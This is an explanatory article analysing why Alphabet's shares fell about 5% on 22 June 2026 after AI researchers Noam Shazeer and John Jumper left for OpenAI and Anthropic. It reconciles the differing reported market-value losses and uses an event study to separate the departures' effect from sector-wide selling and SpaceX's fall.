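# The fall in Alphabet's shares after Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google in June 2026

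## Who left Google, and why would investors care?

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed about 5% lower on Monday 22 June 2026. In the week before, two of Google's most prominent artificial intelligence researchers had announced that they were leaving for competitors. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's main AI models, was going to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was going to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Both companies were still private but were preparing to sell shares to the public.

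### Alphabet, Google DeepMind and Gemini

Almost all of Alphabet's revenue comes from Google. In 2025 that revenue passed $400 billion for the first time, as chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Advertising brings in most of it. Businesses pay to appear beside Google's search results and around YouTube videos, and Google also places advertisements on other companies' websites, a business it calls Google Network. Google Cloud rents computing power and software to other organisations. The Fifth Person, an investment website, gives the breakdown for the last three months of 2025:

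| Business | Revenue ($ billion) | Share of total | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search and other | 63.1 | 55% | +16.7% |
| YouTube advertising | 11.4 | 10% | +8.7% |
| Google Network | 7.8 | 7% | −1.6% |
| Subscriptions, platforms and devices | 13.6 | 12% | +16.7% |
| Google Cloud | 17.7 | 16% | +47.8% |
| Alphabet as a whole | 113.8 | 100% | +18.0% |

The three advertising lines make up about 72% of the total. YouTube is larger than its advertising line because it also sells subscriptions, and the two together brought in more than $60 billion over the year. Cloud is much smaller than Search but was growing nearly three times as fast. It also had a $240 billion backlog of work that customers had ordered and Google had not yet delivered, which Alphabet said had grown by 55% in a single quarter.

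Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, is Alphabet's AI laboratory. It does scientific research and develops Gemini, Google's family of large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code). Google's chatbot app is also called Gemini, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in February 2026 that it had 750 million users.

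Gemini has no line of its own in the table, so its worth to Alphabet is hard to measure. Much of its value is recorded as revenue from other products. Google builds AI into its search engine, and Cloud customers pay for AI models and the machines that run them. Pichai told analysts in July 2026 that AI was a profitable business in itself and a driver of most of the company's others, as Whiting (2026) reported in *Alphabet Reports Strong Q2 With AI Momentum Driving Growth*. In the quarter he was describing, search revenue grew 17%, YouTube advertising 13% and Cloud 82%. If Gemini fell well behind its competitors, the damage could therefore spread to most of what Alphabet sells, though probably over years.

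### Noam Shazeer

Shazeer joined Google in its early years, in 2000, and his work there included the search engine's spelling corrector. In 2017 he and seven other Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, a design for AI models. A Transformer breaks text into small pieces and calculates how much each piece matters to the meaning of every other. It can do this for a whole passage at once, while earlier language models mostly worked through a sentence one word at a time. SiliconANGLE's *Google rehires founders of consumer chatbot startup Character.AI* (2024) describes the advantage as the ability to take a large amount of context into account.

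Google published the Transformer's design, so anyone could build on it, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all do. Competitors therefore already had the design when Shazeer left in 2026. Google stood to lose his future work and his knowledge of how the company builds its models.

Shazeer had already left Google once. He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, helped to build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot that ran on a large language model, but Google was slow to turn it into a product, and both men quit in frustration in 2021. They then founded Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate characters and real people. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, writes that people believe Shazeer wrote an anonymous memo, later leaked, criticizing Google as too bureaucratic and too averse to risk to win in AI. That criticism began to look prescient after OpenAI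 released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Google rehired Shazeer in August 2024 through an unusual deal with Character.AI, the startup he had co-founded. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported that both founders rejoined Google, which licensed the startup's language model technology instead of buying the company. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could still license the technology to others. Some of its research team also moved to Google. Character.AI's investors were to sell their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fortune's (2025) article on the antitrust scrutiny that followed. Press reports put Google's total payment at $2.7 billion.

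The $2.7 billion paid for a licence, the investors' exit and the arrival of other researchers as well as Shazeer's return, though journalists often treat it as the price of hiring him alone. Still, people inside Google widely saw his return as the main reason for paying, according to a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article that OODA Loop, a technology and security site, quotes at length. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake. In the same article, Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford University's AI laboratory, praised Shazeer and then asked, "Is he 20 times as good as other people?"

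After returning to Google, Shazeer became one of three technical leaders of Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. The Decoder, an AI news site, says Google wanted him particularly for its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. When he announced his exit in June 2026, less than two years after his return, he was a vice president of engineering and still a co-lead of Gemini. Jain (2026) reported in *Did Google’s AI Ambitions Take A Hit Twice In A Week?* that he was to oversee research at OpenAI on model architecture, the basic design of the models. His exit left Gemini with two of its three leaders, Dean and Vinyals.

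### John Jumper

*诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将* (听雨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes how Jumper came to AI from physics and chemistry. He took a first degree in physics and mathematics, then began research in theoretical physics at Cambridge, but decided it did not suit him and left with a master's degree. He spent the next three years simulating the motion of proteins at D. E. Shaw Research in New York. For his doctorate at the University of Chicago, he applied machine learning to protein folding. He finished it in 2017 and joined DeepMind about six months later. Although Jumper had no management experience, Hassabis put him in charge of the AlphaFold team.

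AlphaFold addresses an old problem in biology, which is how to work out a protein's shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA quite easily, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Jumper's team presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape from the sequence with an average accuracy of about 90%. DeepMind has since used it to predict more than 200 million structures, and 听雨 says over two million researchers in 190 countries have used them. A later version, AlphaFold 3, extends the predictions to DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. In 2024 Jumper and Hassabis shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington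 for designing new proteins by computer.

Jumper's title on leaving was "VP, Engineering Fellow", according to Singh (2026), in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. He did not co-lead Gemini, although some coverage confuses his role with Shazeer's. His work did extend beyond biology into the commercial contest. 听雨 cites a Bloomberg report that he had recently been a core member of Google's team for AI coding, the use of models to write software. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper several times, says he kept working on proteins and was interested in language models as tools for science. Anthropic did not say what job he would do.

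Neither man publicly explained why he left. In their posts on the social network X, both mostly thanked colleagues, and Jumper wrote that he would start at Anthropic "after taking some time to recharge".

### When investors learned of the departures

Press accounts differ on the day of Shazeer's announcement. Kim (2026), in *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*, gives Wednesday 17 June, while Kahn gives Thursday. The copy of Shazeer's post in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) is dated 18 June, which seems to favour Thursday. But Dey and Cai (2026) filed *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* for Reuters on 17 June and wrote that Shazeer had spoken "on Wednesday".

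Time zones probably explain the difference. X gives every post an ID number that encodes when it was published. The number on a post about the departure by a pseudonymous user, Lisan al Gaib (2026), corresponds to 00:41 Universal Time on 18 June, which was 8:41 on Wednesday evening in New York. Shazeer's news was therefore public by Wednesday night in the United States, when it was already Thursday in London.

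Singh reported the announcement of Jumper's departure on the afternoon of Friday 19 June. Jain is wrong to place it "over the weekend" and to say it came only a day after Shazeer's.

That Friday was Juneteenth, the US public holiday that marks the end of slavery. The brokerage Fidelity, citing the exchanges' calendars, lists both the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq as closed on 19 June 2026. They reopened for regular hours on Monday 22 June, according to TheStreet, a financial news site. Monday was the first session after Jumper's announcement, and investors had had three days to think about it. Anyone who wanted to sell Alphabet shares because of Shazeer alone could have done so on Thursday 18 June, an ordinary trading day, before Jumper said anything.

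### What a share price measures

A share is a small part of the ownership of a company. The company's market value, or market capitalisation, is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. An imaginary company with 10 million shares trading at $100 each has a market value of $1 billion. One morning bad news comes out, and sellers push the price down to $93. Some buyers think the shares are cheap at that price, and it recovers to $95 by the end of the day's trading.

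The $93 is the intraday low, the lowest price of the day. The $95 is the close, and official daily gains and losses are the change from one close to the next. The company lost 7% of its value, or $70 million, measured at the low, and 5%, or $50 million, measured at the close. Alphabet's shares moved similarly on 22 June. Kim reports that they fell by as much as 7% during the day and were down 5.08% at the close. Quartz gave a loss of roughly 5.9% in a story written before trading ended, when the closing price wasn't yet known.

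None of this takes money out of the company's bank account. Shareholders are poorer on paper, and the company has the same customers, staff and profits as the day before. The price can still fall, because buyers of a share are paying for profits that they expect in later years. A textbook formula makes the link explicit. If a company's payments to its shareholders grow at a steady rate for ever, then

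price = next year's payment per share ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the yearly gain that investors demand for tying up their money and taking the risk. Suppose the invented company will pay $5 a share next year, and investors require 9% a year and expect growth of 4%. The price is 5 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), which is $100. Then some news lowers their growth forecast by a quarter of a percentage point, to 3.75%. Next year's payment is still $5, but the price falls by nearly 5%, to 5 ÷ (0.09 − 0.0375), or about $95.

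This formula shows how sensitive a share price can be to opinions about the distant future, although no real company grows at one rate for ever and nobody prices Alphabet so crudely. According to Quartz, Alphabet had raised $141 billion in debt and equity since October 2025 as it built data centres and other infrastructure for AI. Those investments pay off only if customers keep wanting Google's AI for years. An investor who thought losing Shazeer and Jumper was bad for Gemini therefore had a reason to pay less for the shares, even though current sales were healthy.

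Alphabet's revenue was growing when investors sold its shares on 22 June, so a collapse in what it earned from customers does not explain the fall. Ortutay (2026) reported a month later, in *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom*, that revenue for April to June, the quarter that included the fall, rose 24% to $119.8 billion, when analysts had expected about $117 billion. (The profit in that headline nearly equals the revenue, so it cannot have come mainly from advertising and cloud services, and revenue is the better guide to the ordinary business.) Revenue reached $127.6 billion in the following quarter (Li, 2026, *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*).

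## How far did the shares fall, and why do the reported losses differ?

Alphabet lost about $225 billion of market value between the close on Thursday 18 June 2026 and the close on Monday 22 June. Journalists also reported losses of $250 billion, $256 billion, $264 billion and $270 billion, sometimes alongside the same 5% fall in the share price. Most of the larger figures are consistent with prices from earlier on Monday, before the shares recovered part of the loss.

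### The price from May to 22 June

Alphabet's voting Class A shares (GOOGL) and non-voting Class C shares (GOOG) trade on the Nasdaq at slightly different prices, so the reported falls differ too. MarketBeat's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Price, News & Analysis* shows Class A closing on Monday at $349.68, down $18.35 or 4.99%. Class C closed at $348.78, down $18.68 or 5.08%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Parameter, a financial news site, gives a close of $349.56, which matches neither class but is 12 cents below the Class A price.

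The Class A shares moved as follows:

| Time | Price | Compared with the 18 June close |
|---|---|---|
| Record close, 13 May | $402.62 | +9.4% |
| Last close in May | about $380 | +3.3% |
| Close, Thursday 18 June | $368.03 | – |
| Highest price, Monday 22 June | $358.92 | −2.5% |
| Lowest price, Monday 22 June | $341.72 | −7.1% |
| Close, Monday 22 June | $349.68 | −5.0% |
| Evening trading, Monday 22 June | $348.74 | −5.2% |

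On Monday, the shares' highest price was 2.5% below Thursday's price, so part of the fall had already happened by the time the exchange opened. The shares fell further during the morning, but by the close they had regained about 30% of what they had lost at the day's low. About 52 million Class A shares were traded, compared with a daily average of 32 million.

The shares had also been falling for weeks. They lost 8.6% from the record close in May to 18 June, and Monday's fall took the total to 13.1%. Roughly two-thirds of the decline therefore came before Jumper said he was leaving. Monthly prices from StatMuse, a statistics site, show that the shares traded above $408 in May but reached only about $378 in June up to the 22nd. The Motley Fool's *Is AI Genius John Jumper Worth $250 Billion?* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that they reached an all-time high at the start of June and stayed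 near it until the departures.

Even after Monday's fall, the Class A shares were 11.7% above their price at the beginning of 2026 and more than twice their 12-month low of $162, according to MarketBeat. Before the exchange opened on Tuesday 23 June, they were down more than a further 2%, Parameter reported.

### How the fall comes to $225 billion

Working out the loss in dollars takes a share count, which Alphabet publishes every quarter. Besides Classes A and C the company has a small Class B, which does not trade on an exchange and belongs mostly to Google's founders. Owners can convert a Class B share into a Class A share, so it makes sense to value the two alike. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter counts the shares on 15 July, and with those counts the sum is:

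| Class | Shares (million) | Fall per share | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,868 | $18.35 | 107.7 |
| B | 835 | $18.35 | 15.3 |
| C | 5,527 | $18.68 | 103.2 |
| All | 12,230 | | 226.2 |

This count is slightly too late, since Alphabet issued 114 million common shares between the start of April and the end of June, and some of them may not have existed on 22 June. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the previous quarter gives 12,116 million shares on 22 April. With that count the loss is $224.1 billion. The true figure probably lies between the two results. (Alphabet also sold about $19 billion of preferred shares, a separate kind that later converts into ordinary ones. A 5% fall in their value would add less than $1 billion.)

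The sum is close to the $225 billion that Kim gives and that Parameter takes from Dow Jones Market Data, which compiles market statistics. iFeng's *两位AI科学家出走，谷歌单日蒸发掉一个茅台* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, $223.4 billion, and compares the loss to the entire market value of the Chinese liquor company Kweichow Moutai.

### Where the larger figures come from

Alphabet was worth about $4.48 trillion at Thursday's close, using a share count midway between the two filings, so one percentage point is about $45 billion. The reported losses of $225 billion and $270 billion are therefore only one point apart. The share price moved by more than that during Monday. At 11:35 a.m. New York time, the Class C shares were down 6.47%, according to an earlier edition of *Stock Market Update*. That is a loss of about $290 billion.

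The $264 billion figure fits the $346.30 share price that Quartz recorded during the session, 5.9% below Thursday's close. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* pairs $264 billion with a closing fall of around 5%, which would mean a smaller loss. The article probably took the dollar figure from a story published during trading and the percentage from one published afterwards.

Outlook Business' *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures* has the same mismatch. It reports a loss of $270 billion and a fall of "nearly 5%", but a loss of $269 billion or $270 billion would need a fall of 6%. It also dates the loss to 19 June, when the US exchanges were closed.

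Particle.news' *Alphabet Slides as Two Leading DeepMind Researchers Join OpenAI and Anthropic* says more carefully that Alphabet "was set to" lose more than $256 billion, which makes clear that the day was not over. Rallies' *Alphabet Shares Plunge 6% as AI Spending Worries and Top Talent Departures* reports the same amount as a completed loss, with a fall of 6%.

The Motley Fool's figure of $250 billion is harder to explain. Its article describes a loss of over 6% in "the past few days". The figure doesn't seem to cover the rest of that week, although the copy on the trading site Webull is dated 26 June, because Kim's article, published in Seoul on the morning of 23 June, already attributes it to The Motley Fool. The amount also doesn't match the percentage very well, because 6% of Alphabet's value on 18 June was nearly $270 billion. But $250 billion is about 6% of $4.24 trillion, which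 MarketBeat gives as the company's value after Monday's fall. The writer may have applied the percentage to that value instead of the one before the fall.

A different article on Parameter reported the largest loss, roughly $299 billion at the day's lowest point. The shares in fact fell 7.1% at their low, which comes to about $320 billion.

| Reported loss | Source | Fall given in the source | Fall the loss implies |
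|---|---|---|---|
| $223.4 billion | iFeng | none | 5.0% |
| $225 billion | Parameter, Kim | 5%, 5.08% | 5.0% |
| $250 billion | The Motley Fool | over 6%, in a few days | 5.6% |
| $256 billion | Particle.news, Rallies | 6–7%, 6% | 5.7% |
| $264 billion | IBTimes UK | around 5% | 5.9% |
| $270 billion | Outlook Business | nearly 5% | 6.0% |
| $299 billion | Parameter | over 6% | 6.7% |

The Curaçao Chronicle (2026) combined several of these into an estimate of "$225 billion to $270 billion". The loss at the close is uncertain by only about a billion dollars in either direction, because of the share count, so the wider range does not mean that experts disagreed about the size of the loss.

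### Earlier falls

The percentage fall on 22 June was large but not extraordinary. CNBC's *Alphabet paces for worst day in a year after AI talent exits* calls it the steepest since a fall of about 7% in May 2025.

That earlier fall also came from a worry about AI, although no researcher had left. On 7 May 2025 Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine. Cue said that searches in Safari, Apple's web browser, had fallen for the first time the month before, and attributed this to people using AI instead. Apple was considering adding AI search services to the browser. Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be Safari's default search engine, so investors had evidence of a threat to Google's main business from someone in a position to know. The June 2026 news was less direct evidence, because investors had to guess how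 two resignations would affect future products and how those products would affect revenue.

The June 2026 fall was smaller than the 7% fall of May 2025 in percentage terms but larger in dollars. Alphabet had about 12.1 billion shares in May 2025, and StatMuse's prices for that month never rise above about $176. A 7% fall from that price would have erased about $150 billion of market value, and the June 2026 fall erased about 50% more.

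### Was it a record?

Parameter and Kim both say that Alphabet had never lost so much market value in one day, and Parameter attributes the claim to Dow Jones Market Data. Share prices support it for almost all of the company's history.

Before August 2025 the shares had never traded above about $206, which valued the company at no more than $2.5 trillion. To lose $225 billion in a day, the shares would have had to fall by at least 9%. Their largest one-day falls in 2024 and 2025 were about 7%, and the largest loss in value was roughly $180 billion, in February 2025. The shares fell by more than 9% in October 2023, after disappointing results from Google Cloud, but Alphabet was worth much less then, and the loss was about $165 billion.

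CNBC's comparison means that no day between May 2025 and 22 June 2026 brought a steeper percentage fall. A smaller percentage fall could have erased more dollars only if it began from a higher price. The price rose quickly from August 2025, but StatMuse shows it above $368 only from April 2026 onwards. Even at the record close in May, losing $225 billion would have taken a 4.6% fall, so only a fall of between 4.6% and 5% in those last weeks could have matched that loss. The daily prices in Twelve Data's *Historical data* show no fall of that size from late April to 12 May. For the next five weeks, the claim depends on Dow Jones Market Data, which there is no particular reason to doubt.

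The record is probably genuine, but it reflects Alphabet's size more than the severity of the fall. A 5% fall at the start of May 2025, when the shares traded at about $160, would have removed just under $100 billion from Alphabet's market value. Thirteen months later, the same percentage fall removed more than twice as much. By 18 June 2026, a fall of about 4% was enough to exceed the dollar loss of February 2025, when the shares fell about 7%.

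Rankings across companies have the same bias. According to Parameter, a loss of $299 billion would have been the fifth largest in a day for any US company. Smaller companies often fall by 6% or 7% without making that list, because most of them are worth less than $299 billion. The percentage is more useful to a shareholder. Someone with $1,000 in Alphabet lost about $50 on 22 June 2026 and about $70 on 7 May 2025.

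Slashdot's *Alphabet Heads For a $500 Billion Drop In Market Value* (2026) reported that Alphabet was heading for a loss of about $500 billion in market value on 29 October 2026. A loss of that size would have broken the June record.

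## How much of the fall did the departures cause?

Amazon fell almost as far as Alphabet on 22 June without losing anyone comparable, and Microsoft and Meta fell too, though many headlines blamed the departures for Alphabet's fall. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, called the decline "more of a broader sector pullback" over spending on AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026). If Wagner was right, Alphabet would have lost much of the $225 billion even without the departures.

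Economists use event studies for this kind of problem. They estimate how a share would have moved without the news, then ask whether the news can explain the rest of the movement.

### How an event study works

Most shares move partly with the wider market, so the calculation begins there. The economist Craig MacKinlay describes the usual version, the market model, in a 1997 survey called *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*:

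expected return = alpha + (beta × market return)

A return here is a day's percentage change in price. Beta measures how strongly a share responds to the market, so a share with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. Alpha is the share's average return on days when the market stays flat. Researchers estimate both numbers from a run of earlier trading days, 120 of them in MacKinlay's example. They stop before the event so that it cannot distort the benchmark. Then they subtract:

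abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Shares also move for no obvious reason, so the last step is to compare the abnormal return with the share's usual daily noise. The standard deviation measures this noise, and is roughly the typical gap between the actual return and the model's prediction. If the noise follows a bell curve, the gap exceeds two standard deviations, up or down, on about one day in twenty. By convention, researchers call an abnormal return that large statistically significant.

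### The estimate for 22 June

Alphabet's Class C shares fell 5.08% on 22 June, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.37%. Google Finance listed Alphabet's beta, a measure of how much its shares move with the market, as 1.22 in September 2026. The expected return was therefore 1.22 × −0.37%, or −0.45%, which leaves an abnormal return of −4.63%. Each percentage point was worth about $45 billion, so the abnormal loss was a little over $205 billion.

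This calculation leaves out alpha, which would not change the answer much, since Alphabet's price had risen by an average of about 0.3% a day since early May 2025, including the market's contribution. The beta comes from three months after the event, which is not ideal but also makes little difference. *β = 1 DOES A BETTER JOB THAN CALCULATED BETAS*, by Fernández and Bermejo, found that assuming a beta of 1 tracked the annual returns of Dow Jones companies better than calculated betas did. With a beta of 1, Alphabet's abnormal return is −4.71%.

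The choice of benchmark matters far more. The table below uses closing moves from *Stock Market Update*, except for the Nasdaq 100 move, which comes from *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (Couto, 2026). It assumes a beta of 1 in every row except the S&P 500 row.

| Benchmark | Its change on 22 June | Alphabet's abnormal return | Abnormal loss, to the nearest $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
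| Nasdaq 100 | −0.2% | −4.9% | $220 billion |
| S&P 500 (beta of 1.22) | −0.4% | −4.6% | $205 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.3% | −3.8% | $170 billion |
| Meta | −2.3% | −2.8% | $125 billion |
| Microsoft | −3.2% | −1.9% | $85 billion |
| Amazon | −4.8% | −0.3% | $15 billion |
| Average of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | −3.4% | −1.7% | $75 billion |

The Nasdaq Composite fell much more than the Nasdaq 100 on Monday, mostly because of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Its shares, which had begun trading only ten days earlier, fell 16.4% and weighed heavily on the Composite, according to The Star's *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower, dragged by Alphabet and megacap tech* (2026). The smaller fall in the Nasdaq 100 suggests that SpaceX was not yet in that index. The Composite is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary technology share did that day.

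Comparing Alphabet with the broad indexes makes its fall look more specific to the company than it was. Seven of the eleven sectors in the S&P 500 rose on Monday, as did shares in smaller companies. Chipmakers did particularly well, and the memory-chip maker Micron rose 6.8% after announcing an agreement with Anthropic. Wagner described a split between companies "receiving the checks" for AI infrastructure and companies "writing the checks", and Alphabet was one of the biggest spenders on it.

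Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are better benchmarks because they were spending heavily on the same things. Bill Northey, an investment manager quoted in The Star, said the group "tends to trade together on a day-to-day basis". But three companies are a small sample, and each had its own news. Amazon was about to hold its Prime Day sale, and without Amazon the average fall is only 2.8%.

The peers could also have fallen partly because of the departures, if investors concluded that big technology companies in general were losing their best people to the frontier labs. Subtracting the peers' fall would then remove some of the effect the study is meant to measure. But Amazon had a large investment in Anthropic and Microsoft had one in OpenAI, so both stood to gain a little if those labs had just hired well. It seems more likely that something else caused their shares to fall.

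Measuring the noise requires an estimate of how much Alphabet's shares usually move. V-Lab's *Alphabet Inc GARCH Volatility Analysis* (2026), from New York University, forecast volatility of 30.79% a year for 10 June, using a model in which large recent movements raise the estimate for the next day. Dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a daily standard deviation of 1.9%. This includes movements of the whole market, which an event study removes. Assuming, for illustration, that market movements made up 40% of the variance, the remaining noise would be about 1.5% a day.

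Alphabet's abnormal fall was between 2.4 and 3.1 standard deviations against the S&P 500, which is statistically significant. It was only about one standard deviation against the average of the three peers, which is common. So Alphabet clearly did badly compared with the market, but the evidence that it did unusually badly for a company of its kind is much weaker.

### The other news

An abnormal return includes the effect of everything that happened to the company that day. News that investors already knew can be left out of the explanation. If other news was equally bad for Alphabet and its peers, it cannot explain why Alphabet fell further than they did.

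| News | New to investors on 22 June? | Worse for Alphabet than for its peers? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Slightly | No |
| General worry about AI spending | Mostly not | Unclear |
| Alphabet's capital expenditure of $180–190 billion | No | Not clearly |
| Alphabet's stock sale of $80–85 billion | No | Probably |
| SpaceX's fall | Yes | Yes |
| Satya Nadella's interview | Yes | Perhaps |
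| Legal and regulatory news | Mostly not | Probably not |
| Gmail and YouTube outages | Yes | Yes, but probably trivial |

**Interest rates.** Higher rates lower share prices because investors require a higher return. The main shock came on Wednesday 17 June, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, left rates unchanged but published forecasts that implied no cuts in 2026. The largest technology companies all fell that afternoon, a few hours before Shazeer's post. Meta lost 5.4%, Microsoft 3.8% and Amazon 3.5%, according to *Stock Market Update*, and Alphabet's Class A shares lost 2.5%, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Falls 507 Points as Fed Chair Warsh Speaks of Price Stability*.

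The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose a further 0.06 of a percentage point on Monday, to 4.51%. But real estate shares, which are sensitive to rates, gained 1.4% and were the best-performing sector in the S&P 500. They had fallen 2.5% on the Wednesday. If fear of higher rates had driven Monday's selling, real estate shares should have fallen again.

**AI spending.** Alphabet had forecast capital expenditure of $180–190 billion for 2026 with the previous quarter's results, as Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)* shows, so investors had already had weeks to adjust. When Alphabet raised the forecast to $195–205 billion in July, its shares fell more than 7% in a day, as Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) reported. That drop gives an idea of how investors react to new spending plans.

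The plan to sell $80–85 billion of stock, at most about 1.9% of Alphabet's value, was also public before 22 June. New shares spread future profits among more owners, but the company receives cash in exchange, so a sale at a fair price doesn't make existing owners poorer. The plan could still have made investors nervous, since a company with Alphabet's profits had rarely needed to ask shareholders for money.

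The whole group had been borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon and other companies had raised more than $300 billion in AI-related debt since November, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Oninvest. SpaceX launched a bond sale on Monday that could reach $20 billion. News of the sale may have revived an old worry about borrowing, but it had no more to do with Alphabet than with Amazon.

The departures may also have made investors more worried about Alphabet's existing spending plans. *Stock Market Update* says that Jumper's exit "added to lingering concerns" about the company's capital expenditure. An investor could reasonably accept $185 billion of spending by a company with the best researchers, but doubt the same spending once two of them had left. The departures would then have caused the selling that day, even though the investor would talk mostly about data centres. An event study cannot separate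 the effect of the departures from the effect of concerns about spending.

Alphabet owned part of SpaceX, so it lost money directly when SpaceX's shares fell. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) puts the stake at 6.11% at the end of 2025. SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, which diluted the stake to about 5%, according to ICTbusiness' *Alphabet Set to Increase Value by $100 Billion After SpaceX Listing*. Alphabet therefore probably owned about 5% in June.

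SpaceX went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). At the offer price of $135 a share, that implies about 13.1 billion shares. The shares fell by $30.40 each on Monday, so SpaceX lost nearly $400 billion of market value, considerably more than Alphabet did. Alphabet's 5% stake therefore lost about $20 billion. Estimates nearer $10 billion are consistent with SpaceX's share price in the middle of the day, when it was down only about 10%.

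Alphabet would owe tax on its gains if it sold its SpaceX shares, so its shareholders' loss is smaller than the fall in the stake's value. In the second quarter Alphabet booked $99 billion of investment gains, which Fortune reports added $77.1 billion to profit after tax. After adjusting for tax at the same rate, the SpaceX loss is $15 billion to $16 billion. The fall in SpaceX therefore accounts for roughly 7% to 9% of Alphabet's loss, or about 0.4 of a percentage point.

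Even this may be too much. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Alphabet could not yet sell any of its SpaceX shares, because they were under the kind of restrictions that usually follow a public offering. Investors may never have fully priced SpaceX's rise in its first days of trading into Alphabet's shares, in which case the reversal would have lowered them less. Alphabet's shares also rose on Thursday 18 June, even though SpaceX fell 3.8% that day.

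On Sunday 21 June, the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He argued that customers should rely less on the dominant AI providers and that AI was becoming a commodity, a product that buyers can get on similar terms from any supplier. Quartz lists the interview among the pressures on Alphabet's shares. The exchanges were closed on Sunday, so investors could not trade on the interview until Monday.

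A commodity earns thin profits, which would be bad for a company that had raised $141 billion to build AI. Alphabet sells its own models and was perhaps more exposed than Amazon or Meta. But Nadella was giving an opinion that investors had already heard from others. His argument also gave them less reason to worry about the departures, because it matters less which company employs the best model designers if customers can swap one model for another without noticing.

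IBTimes UK's *Google Stock Dips as Alphabet Loses Top AI Talents* names the European Union's AI Act, antitrust scrutiny and lawsuits over social media addiction among the reasons for the fall. All of these were months or years old. InvestingCube's *Alphabet Stock Is Flashing Red. But Is the “Brain Drain” Sentiment Justified?* (2026) adds a recent California legal decision about the design of online platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was at least as exposed to social media rules, but its shares fell less than half as far as Alphabet's.

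Users reported outages of Gmail and YouTube on Monday, according to Traders Union's *Alphabet shares slide as AI talent exits deepen investor concerns*. The outages were new and affected only Google, but a short interruption costs very little compared with the $225 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. Google DeepMind also announced a partnership with the film studio A24 that day, including a $75 million investment, but the deal was too small to move the shares.

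Of the items here, only SpaceX had a measurable effect on Alphabet in particular. The others came too early, also hit other companies, or seem too small. This makes it more likely that the departures caused Alphabet's extra fall, but it doesn't explain why Amazon and Microsoft fell so much.

### Thursday and Monday compared

Thursday 18 June was the only trading day between the two announcements, so investors that day could react to Shazeer's departure but not to Jumper's.

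| | Thursday 18 June | Monday 22 June |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Class C) | +1.5% | −5.1% |
| S&P 500 | +1.1% | −0.4% |
| Average of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | +1.6% | −3.4% |
| Abnormal return against the S&P 500 | +0.2% | −4.6% |
| Abnormal return against the three companies | −0.1% | −1.7% |

Alphabet rose on Thursday by almost exactly as much as its peers. *Stock Market Update* describes the day as a rebound from Wednesday's sell-off. A general rebound can hide bad news about one company, but comparing Alphabet with its peers should correct for that. Investors appear to have reacted little to the loss of Shazeer, a Gemini co-lead, and then strongly to the loss of Jumper, who is best known for work on proteins. This makes it harder to argue that the departures explain most of Monday's fall, since Shazeer's work was much closer to Google's main AI products.

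The departures could plausibly have been a cause. Investors may have seen Shazeer's resignation as a personal matter until Jumper's, within two days, made a problem at Google seem more likely. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, made roughly this point to reporters, saying that two exits "within a couple of days" raised the concern. Some investors may also have needed the long weekend to think. Researchers often allow for slow reactions by adding up the abnormal returns of several days. Here that makes almost no difference, because Thursday's were so close to zero. The two-day total is −4.5% against the S&P 500 and −1.8% against the peers.

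The other explanation is that Monday's fall had more to do with other market events that day than with Jumper's exit. SpaceX dropped 16%, there was a large bond sale, and investors sold the companies spending the most on AI. In this view, Jumper's exit gave them a reason to sell Alphabet first.

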